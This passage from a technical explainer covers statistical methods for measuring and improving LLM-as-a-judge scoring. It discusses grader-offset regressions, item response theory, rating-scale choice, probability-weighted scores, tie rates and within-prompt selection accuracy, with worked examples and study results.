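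### Estimating grader effects with regression

Selection rates can't separate the effects of features that occur together. For example, reports with more tool calls also tend to have more files and longer running times. A regression estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. Sun and colleagues fitted one to the users' votes, controlling for the competing models and eight other features, and found that tool calls had no detectable effect, while more figures made a win more likely. Running the same regression on the judges' votes would show how far their weights differ from the users'.

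Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed a set of regressions that estimate grader effects and compare the graded models at the same time. The simplest one is for pointwise scores. It assumes that behind each whole-number score lies a continuous one, φ, and that a series of cutpoints divides the continuous scale into the scores people see. On a five-point scale, a φ between the third and fourth cutpoints usually produces a 4. The regression has two parts:

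φ = β₀ + β₁ × G

log-odds of a score of j or lower = c_j − φ

G is +1 if the judge gave the score and −1 if a human rater did, and c_j is the cutpoint above score j. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't. A developer collects scores from the judge and the human raters on the same responses, and software estimates the β values and the cutpoints together. The offset between the judge and the human rater is 2β₁.

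For example, suppose β₀ = 0, β₁ = −0.5 and the cutpoint above a score of 3 is 0. The human rater's φ is +0.5, so the log-odds of a score of 3 or lower are −0.5, a probability of 38%. The judge's φ is −0.5, so for the judge that probability is 62%. The human rater therefore gives a 4 or 5 to 62% of responses, and the judge to 38%. The offset is −1 in units of φ, so a developer has to convert it into probabilities like these to see how it affects the scores.

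The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, along with their probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, where Dubois and colleagues developed the method, recommends this approach in its short account, *LLM judges on trial*, because grades are often few or noisy. The range also helps show whether an offset is small enough to ignore. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating the judge and the human rater as equivalent if the whole range lies between −0.18 and +0.18.

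Developers can add more terms to the equation for φ. A term for the model that wrote the response shows which model is better after allowing for the graders' offsets. A term for each combination of grader and model shows whether a judge favours its own model family. With several judges and several human raters, a hierarchical version estimates each group's average and how far each grader is from it.

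The regression can also show whether poor agreement comes from an offset or from inconsistent grading. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between judges and human raters was below zero, which usually means they agree less than chance would predict. When Dubois and colleagues simulated scores from the fitted regression with each grader's offset removed, alpha rose substantially. The graders had mostly agreed on which responses were better but differed in how high they scored them.

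The basic regression can't detect whether a judge compresses or stretches the score range, because all graders share the same cutpoints and β₁ can only move a judge's scores up or down. Terms for combinations of grader and model would capture some of this difference. For example, a developer working with the decompiled code could treat raw and tidied code as two models and see that the judge scored them further apart than the human rater did. Measuring compression across the whole scale would require separate cutpoints for each grader.

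For pairwise comparisons, the regression predicts the probability p that a grader prefers the first-listed model:

log-odds of p = β₀ + β₁(pair of models) + β₂(grader) + β₃(grader) × length difference

β₁ is the advantage of one model over the other, β₂ is the grader's general tendency to prefer the first-listed model, and β₃ measures how much the grader favours longer answers. Suppose two answers would otherwise be an even match and the first is one unit longer. If β₃ is 0.1 for human raters and 0.6 for the judge, people prefer the longer answer 52% of the time and the judge does so 65% of the time. Other features, such as tool calls, could replace length. This version has no place for ties, but a developer could use the regression for scores instead and treat "B better", "tie" and "A better" as three ordered scores.

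A positive β₃ may partly reflect longer answers being better, because the regression has no separate measure of quality. Dubois and colleagues therefore go too far in reading it as a bias towards length regardless of quality. The difference between the judge's β₃ and the human raters' is more informative, since both graded the same pairs. The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they show how to apply the method but not how large these effects are in real judges.

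### Comparing ranges with item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use it to separate the quality of a response from the way a judge uses its scale. Each response has an unobserved quality θ, and the probability that it scores k or higher is

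P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring at least k, and α sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. If α is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, a response of quality 1 has a 73% chance of scoring 4 or more. A lenient judge has low thresholds. If a judge rarely gives scores outside the middle of the scale, its lowest and highest thresholds are far apart.

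Choi and colleagues first check whether a judge is consistent with itself. They give it four versions of the same task: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some synonyms. The judge passes if the version hardly affects how tightly each score groups responses of similar quality, and if at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects real differences rather than estimation error. They tested seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 20 criteria for text and images, and none passed on every criterion.

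Choi and colleagues compare the range of quality each judge's scores cover with the range for human raters. For each grader, the range is the median quality of the responses given the highest score minus the median quality of those given the lowest. The ratio of the judge's range to the human range was above 1 in 136 of the 140 combinations of judge and criterion, and reached 4.40 for image quality. For helpfulness on HelpSteer2, it was between 1.58 and 1.86. They conclude that judges perceive wider differences in quality than people do.

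A judge that bunches its scores in the middle can still have a ratio above 1, so this does not necessarily contradict the evidence of compression. The method estimates quality separately for the judge and the human raters, each on a scale with a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The range therefore depends heavily on how rarely a grader uses its extreme scores.

The ratio of the judge's quality range to the humans' can be high even when the judge's scores are more compressed, so a high ratio isn't evidence that a judge exaggerates score gaps. In the table of score distributions near the start, the judge gave 70 of the 100 responses a 3. The humans gave their lowest score to 10 responses and their highest to 15. If both graders rank responses without error, the median qualities of those groups are −1.64 and +1.44, a range of 3.08. The judge also gave its lowest score, a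 2, to 10 responses, but it gave its highest, a 5, to only five. Its medians are −1.64 and +1.96, a range of 3.60, which is 1.17 times the humans' range.

Choi and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of estimated quality and found values from 0.15 to 0.61. They suggest that a large distance with a ratio near 1 indicates leniency or severity. But the thresholds can absorb much of a constant offset, so comparing average scores directly is a safer test.

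Choi and colleagues' most useful check is a plot of the judge's estimate of quality against the human score. For the coherence of summaries, the line rose for every judge, though with different slopes. They call this a calibration mismatch, because judges and people seem to measure the same thing on different scales. For the quality of edited images, the line flattened or fell in places, and the judges' scores had almost no correlation with the human ones. They call this a validity gap, because the judges may be measuring something else.

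The method doesn't yet cover pairwise comparisons, but the distinction between a calibration mismatch and a validity gap matters for pairs too. A judge with a calibration mismatch usually ranks the two responses correctly but gets the size of the score gap wrong, so rescaling can help. A judge with a validity gap often ranks them in the wrong order, and shifting or stretching the scores doesn't correct that.

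## Rating scales and how a score is read from the judge

Item response theory treats a rating scale as a set of thresholds on a continuous sense of quality. Developers can give human raters and a judge the same labels, but each grader has its own thresholds.

Suppose human raters and a judge agree exactly on the quality of every answer, on an unseen scale from 0 to 100, but have these thresholds:

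| Lowest quality that earns | a 2 | a 3 | a 4 | a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Judge | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 |

Although the judge and the human raters agree completely about quality, they disagree about which pairs are tied. The judge gives a 3 to both answers in a pair with qualities of 65 and 45, while the raters give them a 4 and a 3. For a pair with qualities of 72 and 62, the judge gives a 4 and a 3, while the raters give both a 4. The judge's scores also bunch at 3, because it gives that score to any quality from 30 to 70.

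Human raters can adjust their thresholds as they see more responses, and their training often includes examples of each score. A judge can't adjust between separate calls, so its thresholds come from the prompt and from what it learned about such scales in training. The resulting scores can be very coarse. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps, but all 15 of its scores on one set of essays were either 3.5 or 7.5, while another grader's ranged from 4 to 10. Haiku's written comments were coherent legal analyses, so the problem seems to be how it used the scale.

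### Changing the range of numbers

The range of a rating scale can change a judge's scores even when the quality of the responses stays the same. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the range, keeping the responses, criteria and judge the same, and converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale. GPT-5-mini's average score on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 97.4 with the 0–5 range and 93.3 with the 0–100 range. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, 24% of individual scores moved by more than 10 points. Rounding can't explain moves that large, because the steps of a 0–5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion, so rounding to the nearest step moves a score by at most 10 points.

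GPT-5-mini seems to favour certain numbers near the top of a range, even when they aren't the maximum. When Kim and colleagues asked it for a score from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to 80 out of 100. With the 0–5 range, it gave the top score in 78.9% of cases. Telling it to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent response reduced the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale. That share fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of maths problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, where quality is more a matter of judgment.

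No developer would choose a range of 6.2 to 7.2, but defining the top score in words takes little effort on any scale. The study has no human raters, so it can't show which range brings a judge's scores closest to those of human raters.

### Agreement with human raters on three scales

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human raters on three scales: 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The study took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, including chatbot answers, summaries and sentences to rate for toxicity. Twelve graduate students scored all 150 items on every scale, in random order. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same without extended reasoning. Everyone could give fractional scores, so the study tested the effect of a scale's range, not its number of steps.

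Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + grader variance + error variance)

Grader variance arises when some graders score higher than others overall. A constant offset therefore lowers the ICC but does not change an ordinary correlation. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a judge adds 1 point to each score, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.67.

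To compare people with judges, Li and colleagues averaged the 12 human scores and the six judges' scores for each item, then calculated the ICC between the two averages. The table also gives the reliability of each group's average.

| Scale | Reliability of human average | Reliability of judges' average | Agreement between humans and judges | Average difference (share of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
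| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement with people was highest on the 0–5 scale, but its lead over the 0–100 scale is too small to rely on. When Li and colleagues reran Gemini at four temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, its agreement with people on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784.

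The judges agreed less with the human raters on the 0–10 scale than on the 0–5 scale, and the human raters may be the reason. The raters were least consistent with one another on the 0–10 scale, while the judges were most consistent on it. Moving from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the judges' agreement with the six men from 0.839 to 0.751, but with the six women only from 0.831 to 0.805. A few raters who used the 0–10 scale differently could account for much of the drop.

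The best scale also varied by task. The 0–5 scale came first on four of the six benchmarks, but 0–10 did best on MT-Bench, which uses chatbot answers and is the benchmark closest to response pairs. Agreement on MT-Bench was 0.570 for 0–10, 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100, though this result rests on 25 items. Agreement varied more by task than by scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, compared with 0.517 on MT-Bench.

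In a newer test of ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, finer scales produced smaller errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had the models rate the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences on four scales, then converted the scores to the 1–7 scale that human raters had used. The average error per sentence was 0.44 points for the two finer scales (0–1 with decimals and 0–100) and 0.55 points for the two coarser ones (1–7 and −3 to 3).

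Much of that difference may come from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges treated zero as "neutral" when it was supposed to mean moderately toxic. Without that scale, changing the range shifted a judge's average toxicity score by only 0.07 points. The problem may not affect response pairs, because zero on a preference scale is neutral, meaning that neither response is better.

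No scale suited every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three best judges of sentiment on the seven-point scales and among the three worst on 0–100. A developer therefore has to test a few scales with the intended judge, on the kind of responses it will grade.

### The mean score and the likeliest score

Just before a judge writes its score, it has a probability for each possible next token (a word, number or piece of one). Normally the developer sees only the token it writes, which is often the likeliest one. Some models also make the probabilities available, and the developer can use them to calculate a mean score:

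mean score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)

For the two rice answers, a judge might have these probabilities:

| | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Likeliest score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5% | 55% | 40% | 8 | 8.35 |
| Answer B | 40% | 55% | 5% | 8 | 7.65 |

The two answers have the same most likely score, but answer A's mean score is 0.70 points higher. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument for using the mean, since very different probability distributions can have the same most likely score.

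Wang and colleagues compared the two methods with four judges that are now old: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. They used 2,985 response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with one correct choice per pair, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for picking the right response, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong one. The mean did better in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, grading format, prompt and test set. When GPT-4o scored responses separately without first writing an explanation, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

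Ties account for nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean earned 72% of the available points, compared with 50% for a tie. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues raised accuracy slightly further, to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama, by lowering each mean according to how far the judge's probabilities extended below it, which penalises responses that might be bad.

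The mean can be hard to obtain, because commercial services often return only the 20 most likely tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) gives any missing score a probability of 0.00001. It also has to search the judge's output for the score, because an explanation may contain other digits, as in "Step 2". Some models write numbers one digit at a time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, did this, so a method that read only the first token would have recorded a score of 85 as 8. A yes/no question avoids this problem. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no", which gives a continuous score from a two-label scale.

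### Nine points or ninety-nine

A finer scale should produce fewer ties, but this depends on how the developer reads the score. Wang and colleagues compared a 1–9 scale with a 1–99 scale. The table shows the share of RewardBench pairs that tied when the judges gave no written reasoning.

| Score used | GPT-4o, 9 points | GPT-4o, 99 points | Llama-3.1-8B, 9 points | Llama-3.1-8B, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
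| Likeliest score | 17% | 20% | 35% | 24% |
| Median | 17% | 9% | 29% | 11% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 16% | 3% | 26% | 7% |

GPT-4o's most likely scores for the two responses tied slightly more often on a 99-point scale than on a nine-point one, and their accuracy was 81.7%, down from 84.0% on the nine-point scale. One reason is that judges favour round numbers. On MT-Bench, after writing an explanation, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for each number next to a multiple of 5. The 19 multiples of 5 between 1 and 99 therefore received about two-thirds of the probability. The most likely score will usually be one of them, so a 99-point scale behaves much like a 19-point one.

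Rounded means were more accurate on the 99-point scale than on the nine-point scale, with GPT-4o's accuracy rising from 85.2% to 86.5%. With unrounded means, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.7% and Llama's stayed at 79.3%. So there is little reason to use 99 points if the developer can calculate an unrounded mean.

The tie rate therefore depends partly on how the developer chooses to read scores from the judge. On the 99-point scale, Wang and colleagues got a tie rate of 20% or 3% from the same GPT-4o probabilities, depending on how they turned those probabilities into scores. Comparing a judge's tie rate with the human tie rate means little unless the developer also reports how they read the scores.

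### How written reasoning narrows the distribution

Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. Once it has written that one answer is "thorough and accurate", a high score is almost certain, and the probabilities no longer show the initial uncertainty. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the score distribution was 0.82 points on the nine-point scale without written reasoning and 0.31 with it. With reasoning, the mean score is close to the most likely score.

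When the judges gave numerical scores and Wang and colleagues used the mean, leaving out written reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B scoring responses separately, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3%. But the three smaller judges needed written reasoning when they named the better response directly. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

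Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt for each format, and all four judges predate today's reasoning models. Averaging the scores from several separate explanations might restore some of the lost spread, but they didn't test that.

There is little evidence on newer models. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty about its final answer still predicted its mistakes after it had reasoned at length. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones no better than chance (0.492, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, it remained useful, at 0.716. These models were answering yes/no questions about images, not judging responses, but the results suggest that uncertainty stays informative after reasoning in at least some models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the amount of reasoning only when their judges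 marked answers as correct or incorrect, and found no effect on accuracy.

The spread of a judge's probabilities also carries some information about human disagreement. Wang and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between GPT-4o's helpfulness scores and the distribution of human ratings for responses from HelpSteer2. On the five-point scale, the average distance was 0.75 points when they used all of GPT-4o's probabilities and 0.87 when they used only its most likely score. Its probabilities also tended to be more spread out on responses that raters disagreed on more, but the correlation was only 0.24.

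### Two, three or five options

For pairwise comparison, Wang and colleagues tested three preference scales: a two-option scale (A or B), a three-option scale that adds a tie, and a five-option scale that also separates "slightly better" from "significantly better".

Wang and colleagues used two measures, accuracy and squared error. Accuracy measures how often the judge picks the response that the raters preferred. Squared error measures how far the judge's probability for a response is from the share of raters who chose it. If 60% of raters choose answer A, a judge that gives A a probability of 100% has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and one that gives it 60% has an error of zero. For MT-Bench, they calculated accuracy only on unanimous pairs, but squared error on all 1,814 pairs. The table gives GPT-4o's results on MT-Bench.

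| Options | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, without | Squared error, with reasoning | Squared error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.3% | 85.9% | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 86.6% | 85.4% | 0.132 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 84.7% | 85.8% | 0.129 | 0.087 |

The two-option scale was the most accurate overall for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. However, GPT-4o's lowest squared error on MT-Bench came from the five-option scale without written reasoning. Extra options let the judge express a slight preference, which helps when raters are divided. On RewardBench, where each pair has one correct choice, the two-option scale without reasoning also had the lowest squared error, at 0.077 compared with 0.106 for five options. A developer who only needs the winner should probably offer two options, but one who wants to predict how human votes will split has a reason to try five.

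### Combining the two orders of presentation

A developer who shows the judge each pair in both orders to counter position bias has to decide whether to combine the results before or after picking a winner. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when B comes first. If the developer picks a winner for each order, A wins one and B wins the other, so the pair is a tie. If the developer averages the probabilities first, A has a 65% chance and wins.

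With Llama-3.1-8B and the three-option scale, taking the most likely verdict from each response order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. Llama often reversed its verdict when the responses swapped places, but it tended to assign its verdict a higher probability when that verdict was correct. GPT-4o reversed its verdict less often, and its accuracy rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

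Combining the orders first can increase squared error if the developer then keeps only the likeliest verdict. Llama's rose from 0.240 to 0.265 because pairs that would have been ties now had a definite winner, which was sometimes wrong. Using the mean preference avoids most of this trade-off. Its accuracy was 73.2% whether Wang and colleagues combined the orders before or after calculating the mean, and its squared error was 0.222 or lower.

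### Comparing scores across prompts

Even a perfect set of comparisons shows only how the responses to one prompt relate to each other. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, makes this clear. It gives each response a score θ and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Adding 10 to both scores in a pair changes nothing, because only the difference between them counts. Two excellent answers to one prompt can therefore have the same scores as two terrible answers to another. Score gaps may not be comparable across prompts either, since a judge can be more decisive on some prompts than on others.

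Questions that apply to every prompt can supply the missing scale. If a judge checks two responses against the same list of yes/no criteria, the developer can tell which one scores higher. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference can't be converted back into criterion scores, because it doesn't show which criteria either response met.

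*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with shared criteria to score documents that a search engine might return for a query, rather than responses to a prompt. The judge first compares the documents for each query in groups of ten, which gives every document a Bradley–Terry score. It then checks each document against five increasingly strict criteria: whether the document is on topic, contains useful information, discusses the specific thing in the query, answers the question directly and treats the topic in depth.

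The criteria act as thresholds that are the same for every query. For each query, a statistical model estimates a shift α and a stretch τ that make the scores fit the yes/no answers as well as possible:

calibrated score = τ × θ + α

P(document meets criterion c) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ_c(calibrated score − β_c))

The second formula comes from item response theory and has a threshold β_c and a steepness γ_c for each criterion. For "answers the question directly", β is 0.71 and γ is 1.16. Suppose two documents from different queries each have a Bradley–Terry score of 2. If both queries have a stretch of 1, but the first has a shift of 0 and the second a shift of −2, the calibrated scores are 2 and 0. The formula then gives the first document an 82% chance of answering its question directly and the second a 30% chance.

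Schmidt and colleagues tested the method against 7,080 grades from 46 people who didn't see the scores. The rank correlation between each query's average score and its average human grade was 0.538 before calibration and 0.795 after. The stretch varied about threefold between queries, so the same gap in Bradley–Terry scores could represent a much larger difference in relevance on one query than on another.

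Because the stretch is always positive, calibration never changes the order of documents within a query, even when the judge's order is wrong. The human graders also answered questions that resembled the judge's criteria, which may have raised the correlation. Cohere funded the study, employed its researchers, and sells two of the 14 ranking systems they evaluated with the method.

Schmidt and colleagues suggest using shared criteria to calibrate comparisons of chatbot answers too, but they haven't tried it. Five criteria provide at least 750 yes/no answers for estimating the shift and stretch when each query has 150 documents, but only ten when each prompt has two responses. A developer would therefore probably need more criteria or more responses to each prompt.

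## Clustered scores and ties

When a judge scores responses separately, the number of ties depends heavily on how it spreads its scores. Let p_k be the share of responses that get score k. If two scores are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that both equal k is p_k × p_k. Adding this up over every score on the scale gives the chance of a tie:

P(tie) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_n²

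Suppose a judge has a ten-point scale but gives only 7s, 8s and 9s, with frequencies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Two of its scores tie 38% of the time (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09). If human raters spread their scores over five values, with frequencies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, two of their scores tie 26% of the time (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01).

Dividing 1 by the tie chance gives the number of equally used scores that would tie as often, which is 2.6 for this judge and 3.8 for the raters. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, report a similar count for three real judges that scored 15,406 candidate answers. The judges' scores on a 0–100 scale were equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, two to three times as many as on a 1–5 scale. Two independent scores spread evenly over that many levels would tie 8–14% of the time.

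Responses to the same prompt usually tie more often than the overall score frequencies imply, because they resemble each other. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and the judge gives their responses an 8 (40% of the time) or a 9 (60%). The other half are hard, and their responses get a 7 (40%) or an 8 (60%). The overall frequencies of 7, 8 and 9 are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, but two responses to the same prompt tie 52% of the time (0.16 + 0.36).

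Both effects appear in a small public dataset that Sood (2026) reanalysed in *From Scores to Signs*. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 480 answers to Chatbot Arena prompts, and 61% of its scores were exactly 0.85 out of 1. If pairs were drawn independently, 37% would tie at that value alone, and Sood's accuracy figures imply a total tie rate of about 40% when the pairs mix prompts. The judge's tie rate varied widely with the kind of pair. When two similar systems answered the same prompt, it tied 21 of 29 pairs (72%), but when one of the two systems was deliberately unhelpful, it tied only 2 of 20.

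The choice of judge can matter too. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares models that graded solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, gave scores near 10. Gondara and colleagues found that the number of usable levels depended on the format and hardly on the judge, but they tested only three judges.

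### Scores near the top of the scale

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured clustering in 12 open models, three of them trained as judges. Each model scored two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, one that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected, and scored every response ten times. On the ten-point scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, one of the trained judges, gave the rejected responses averages between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

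The scores also varied between runs. Even the steadiest models gave a response its most common score only 70–80% of the time, and the least steady did so 40–50% of the time. This matters more when scores cluster, because a difference of one point is then most of the range. Suppose a judge gives each of two equally good answers an 8 with probability 0.75 and a 9 with probability 0.25. It will score one higher than the other in 37.5% of pairs by chance. Girrbach and colleagues sampled the models' output with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so a judge that always gives its most likely score would vary less.

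Two accuracy measures show the effect on pairs. Strict accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the preferred response scored higher, while lenient accuracy also accepts a tie. The difference between them is the tie rate, which was 43–69% on the five-point scale and 23–48% on the ten-point scale. The table splits the results for two of the models into right, tied and wrong. The last column counts each tie as half a point, which is the average result of breaking ties with a coin toss.

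| Judge and scale | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

Moving to a ten-point scale halved InternLM's tie rate, but it preferred the right response in only half of the pairs it no longer tied, so a lower tie rate is not an improvement by itself. Llama preferred the right response in more than half of such pairs, so the extra points carried some information in its case.

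Some common statistics hide ties. Kendall's tau subtracts the number of pairs the judge ranks wrongly from the number it ranks correctly, then divides by a total. The τ_a version divides by the number of all pairs, while τ_b adjusts the total for ties. For example, on 100 pairs with a clear human preference, judge X might tie 80, rank 18 correctly and rank 2 wrongly, while judge Y ties none, ranks 65 correctly and ranks 35 wrongly.

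| | τ_a | τ_b | Right, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 16 / 100 = 0.16 | 16 / √(100 × 20) = 0.36 | 58% |
| Judge Y | 30 / 100 = 0.30 | 30 / √(100 × 100) = 0.30 | 65% |

Judge X scores higher on τ_b, but a developer who has to pick a winner would do better with judge Y. Gondara and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. Among the formats they tested, a yes/no verdict ranked first on τ_b but last on τ_a and on how often it picked the best answer. It left several answers tied for the top in 77–78% of prompts. However, when they used the formats to choose training data and fine-tuned 66 models on it, they detected no difference in model quality between formats.

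### Finer scores from inside the model

Girrbach and colleagues tested three ways to get a finer score from the same model. Two of them, the mean of the score probabilities and the probability of "yes", are described in the previous section. The third is a probe, which takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before it writes its score, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights come from training on responses labelled good or bad, and the judge itself stays unchanged.

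The table shows average accuracy over ten sets of response pairs, with ties between written scores broken at random.

| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Mean of probabilities | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

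Taking the mean helped three of the judges by 4 to 6 points but made Qwen3 14B much worse. Prometheus scored 0% because it didn't follow the instruction to output only a number. Probes worked with both models, which suggests that their activations held information about quality that their output probabilities didn't show. But a probe needs labelled training data and access to the model's internals, so a developer can't use one with a commercial model that returns only text.

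The methods in this comparison also differ in more than how the score is read. The judges had to write feedback before giving a written score, while the other methods took a score from the model before it had written anything. Much of the benchmark data also records GPT-4's preferences. On the human preferences in MT-Bench, taking the mean raised accuracy only from 65% to 67–68% for the three judges it helped. The finer scores helped these judges separate two answers but barely changed their correlations with the reference ratings of single responses.

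### Choosing the best of four answers

Ties do the most harm when a developer uses the scores to choose an answer. Landesberg's 5,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena. Each had four candidate answers from Llama models: two from the same 70B model, a third from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. The judge, which Landesberg names as GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt, it gave both answers the same score 66.5% of the time. The reference scores that came with the dataset tied 16.1% of these pairs.

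Landesberg measures the value of the judge's choices by how much of the possible gain they recover:

recovered gain = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is an average reference score. If four answers have reference scores of 90, 70, 69 and 68, the best choice scores 90 and a random choice scores 74.25 on average. A judge that gives all four the same score can only pick at random, so it recovers none of the possible gain. Over the 5,000 prompts, the judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

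The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 within prompts. To calculate the within-prompt correlation, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, separately for the judge and the reference, and correlated the differences. A small invented example shows how different the two correlations can be.

| Prompt | Answer | Reference | Judge | Reference minus prompt average | Judge minus prompt average |
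|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90 | 85 | +5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | B | 80 | 90 | −5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | A | 50 | 55 | +5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | B | 40 | 50 | −5 | −2.5 |

The overall correlation here is 0.96, because both sets of scores are high for prompt 1 and low for prompt 2. The within-prompt correlation is zero, and the judge picks the right winner on only one of the two prompts.

In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 contributes only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts got good answers. The judge also compressed the differences within prompts. When two answers to the same prompt were 10 points apart in the reference scores, the judge's scores differed by an average of 1.8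 points in the same direction.

Landesberg then tried five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Tied pairs | Within-prompt correlation | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 had by far the fewest ties and the highest gain. But the other four judges had tie rates similar to one another, and their gains ranged from 18.6% to 47.7%, so the tie rate is a poor guide to how good a judge's choices are. The within-prompt correlation is a better guide.

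### Who gave the scores

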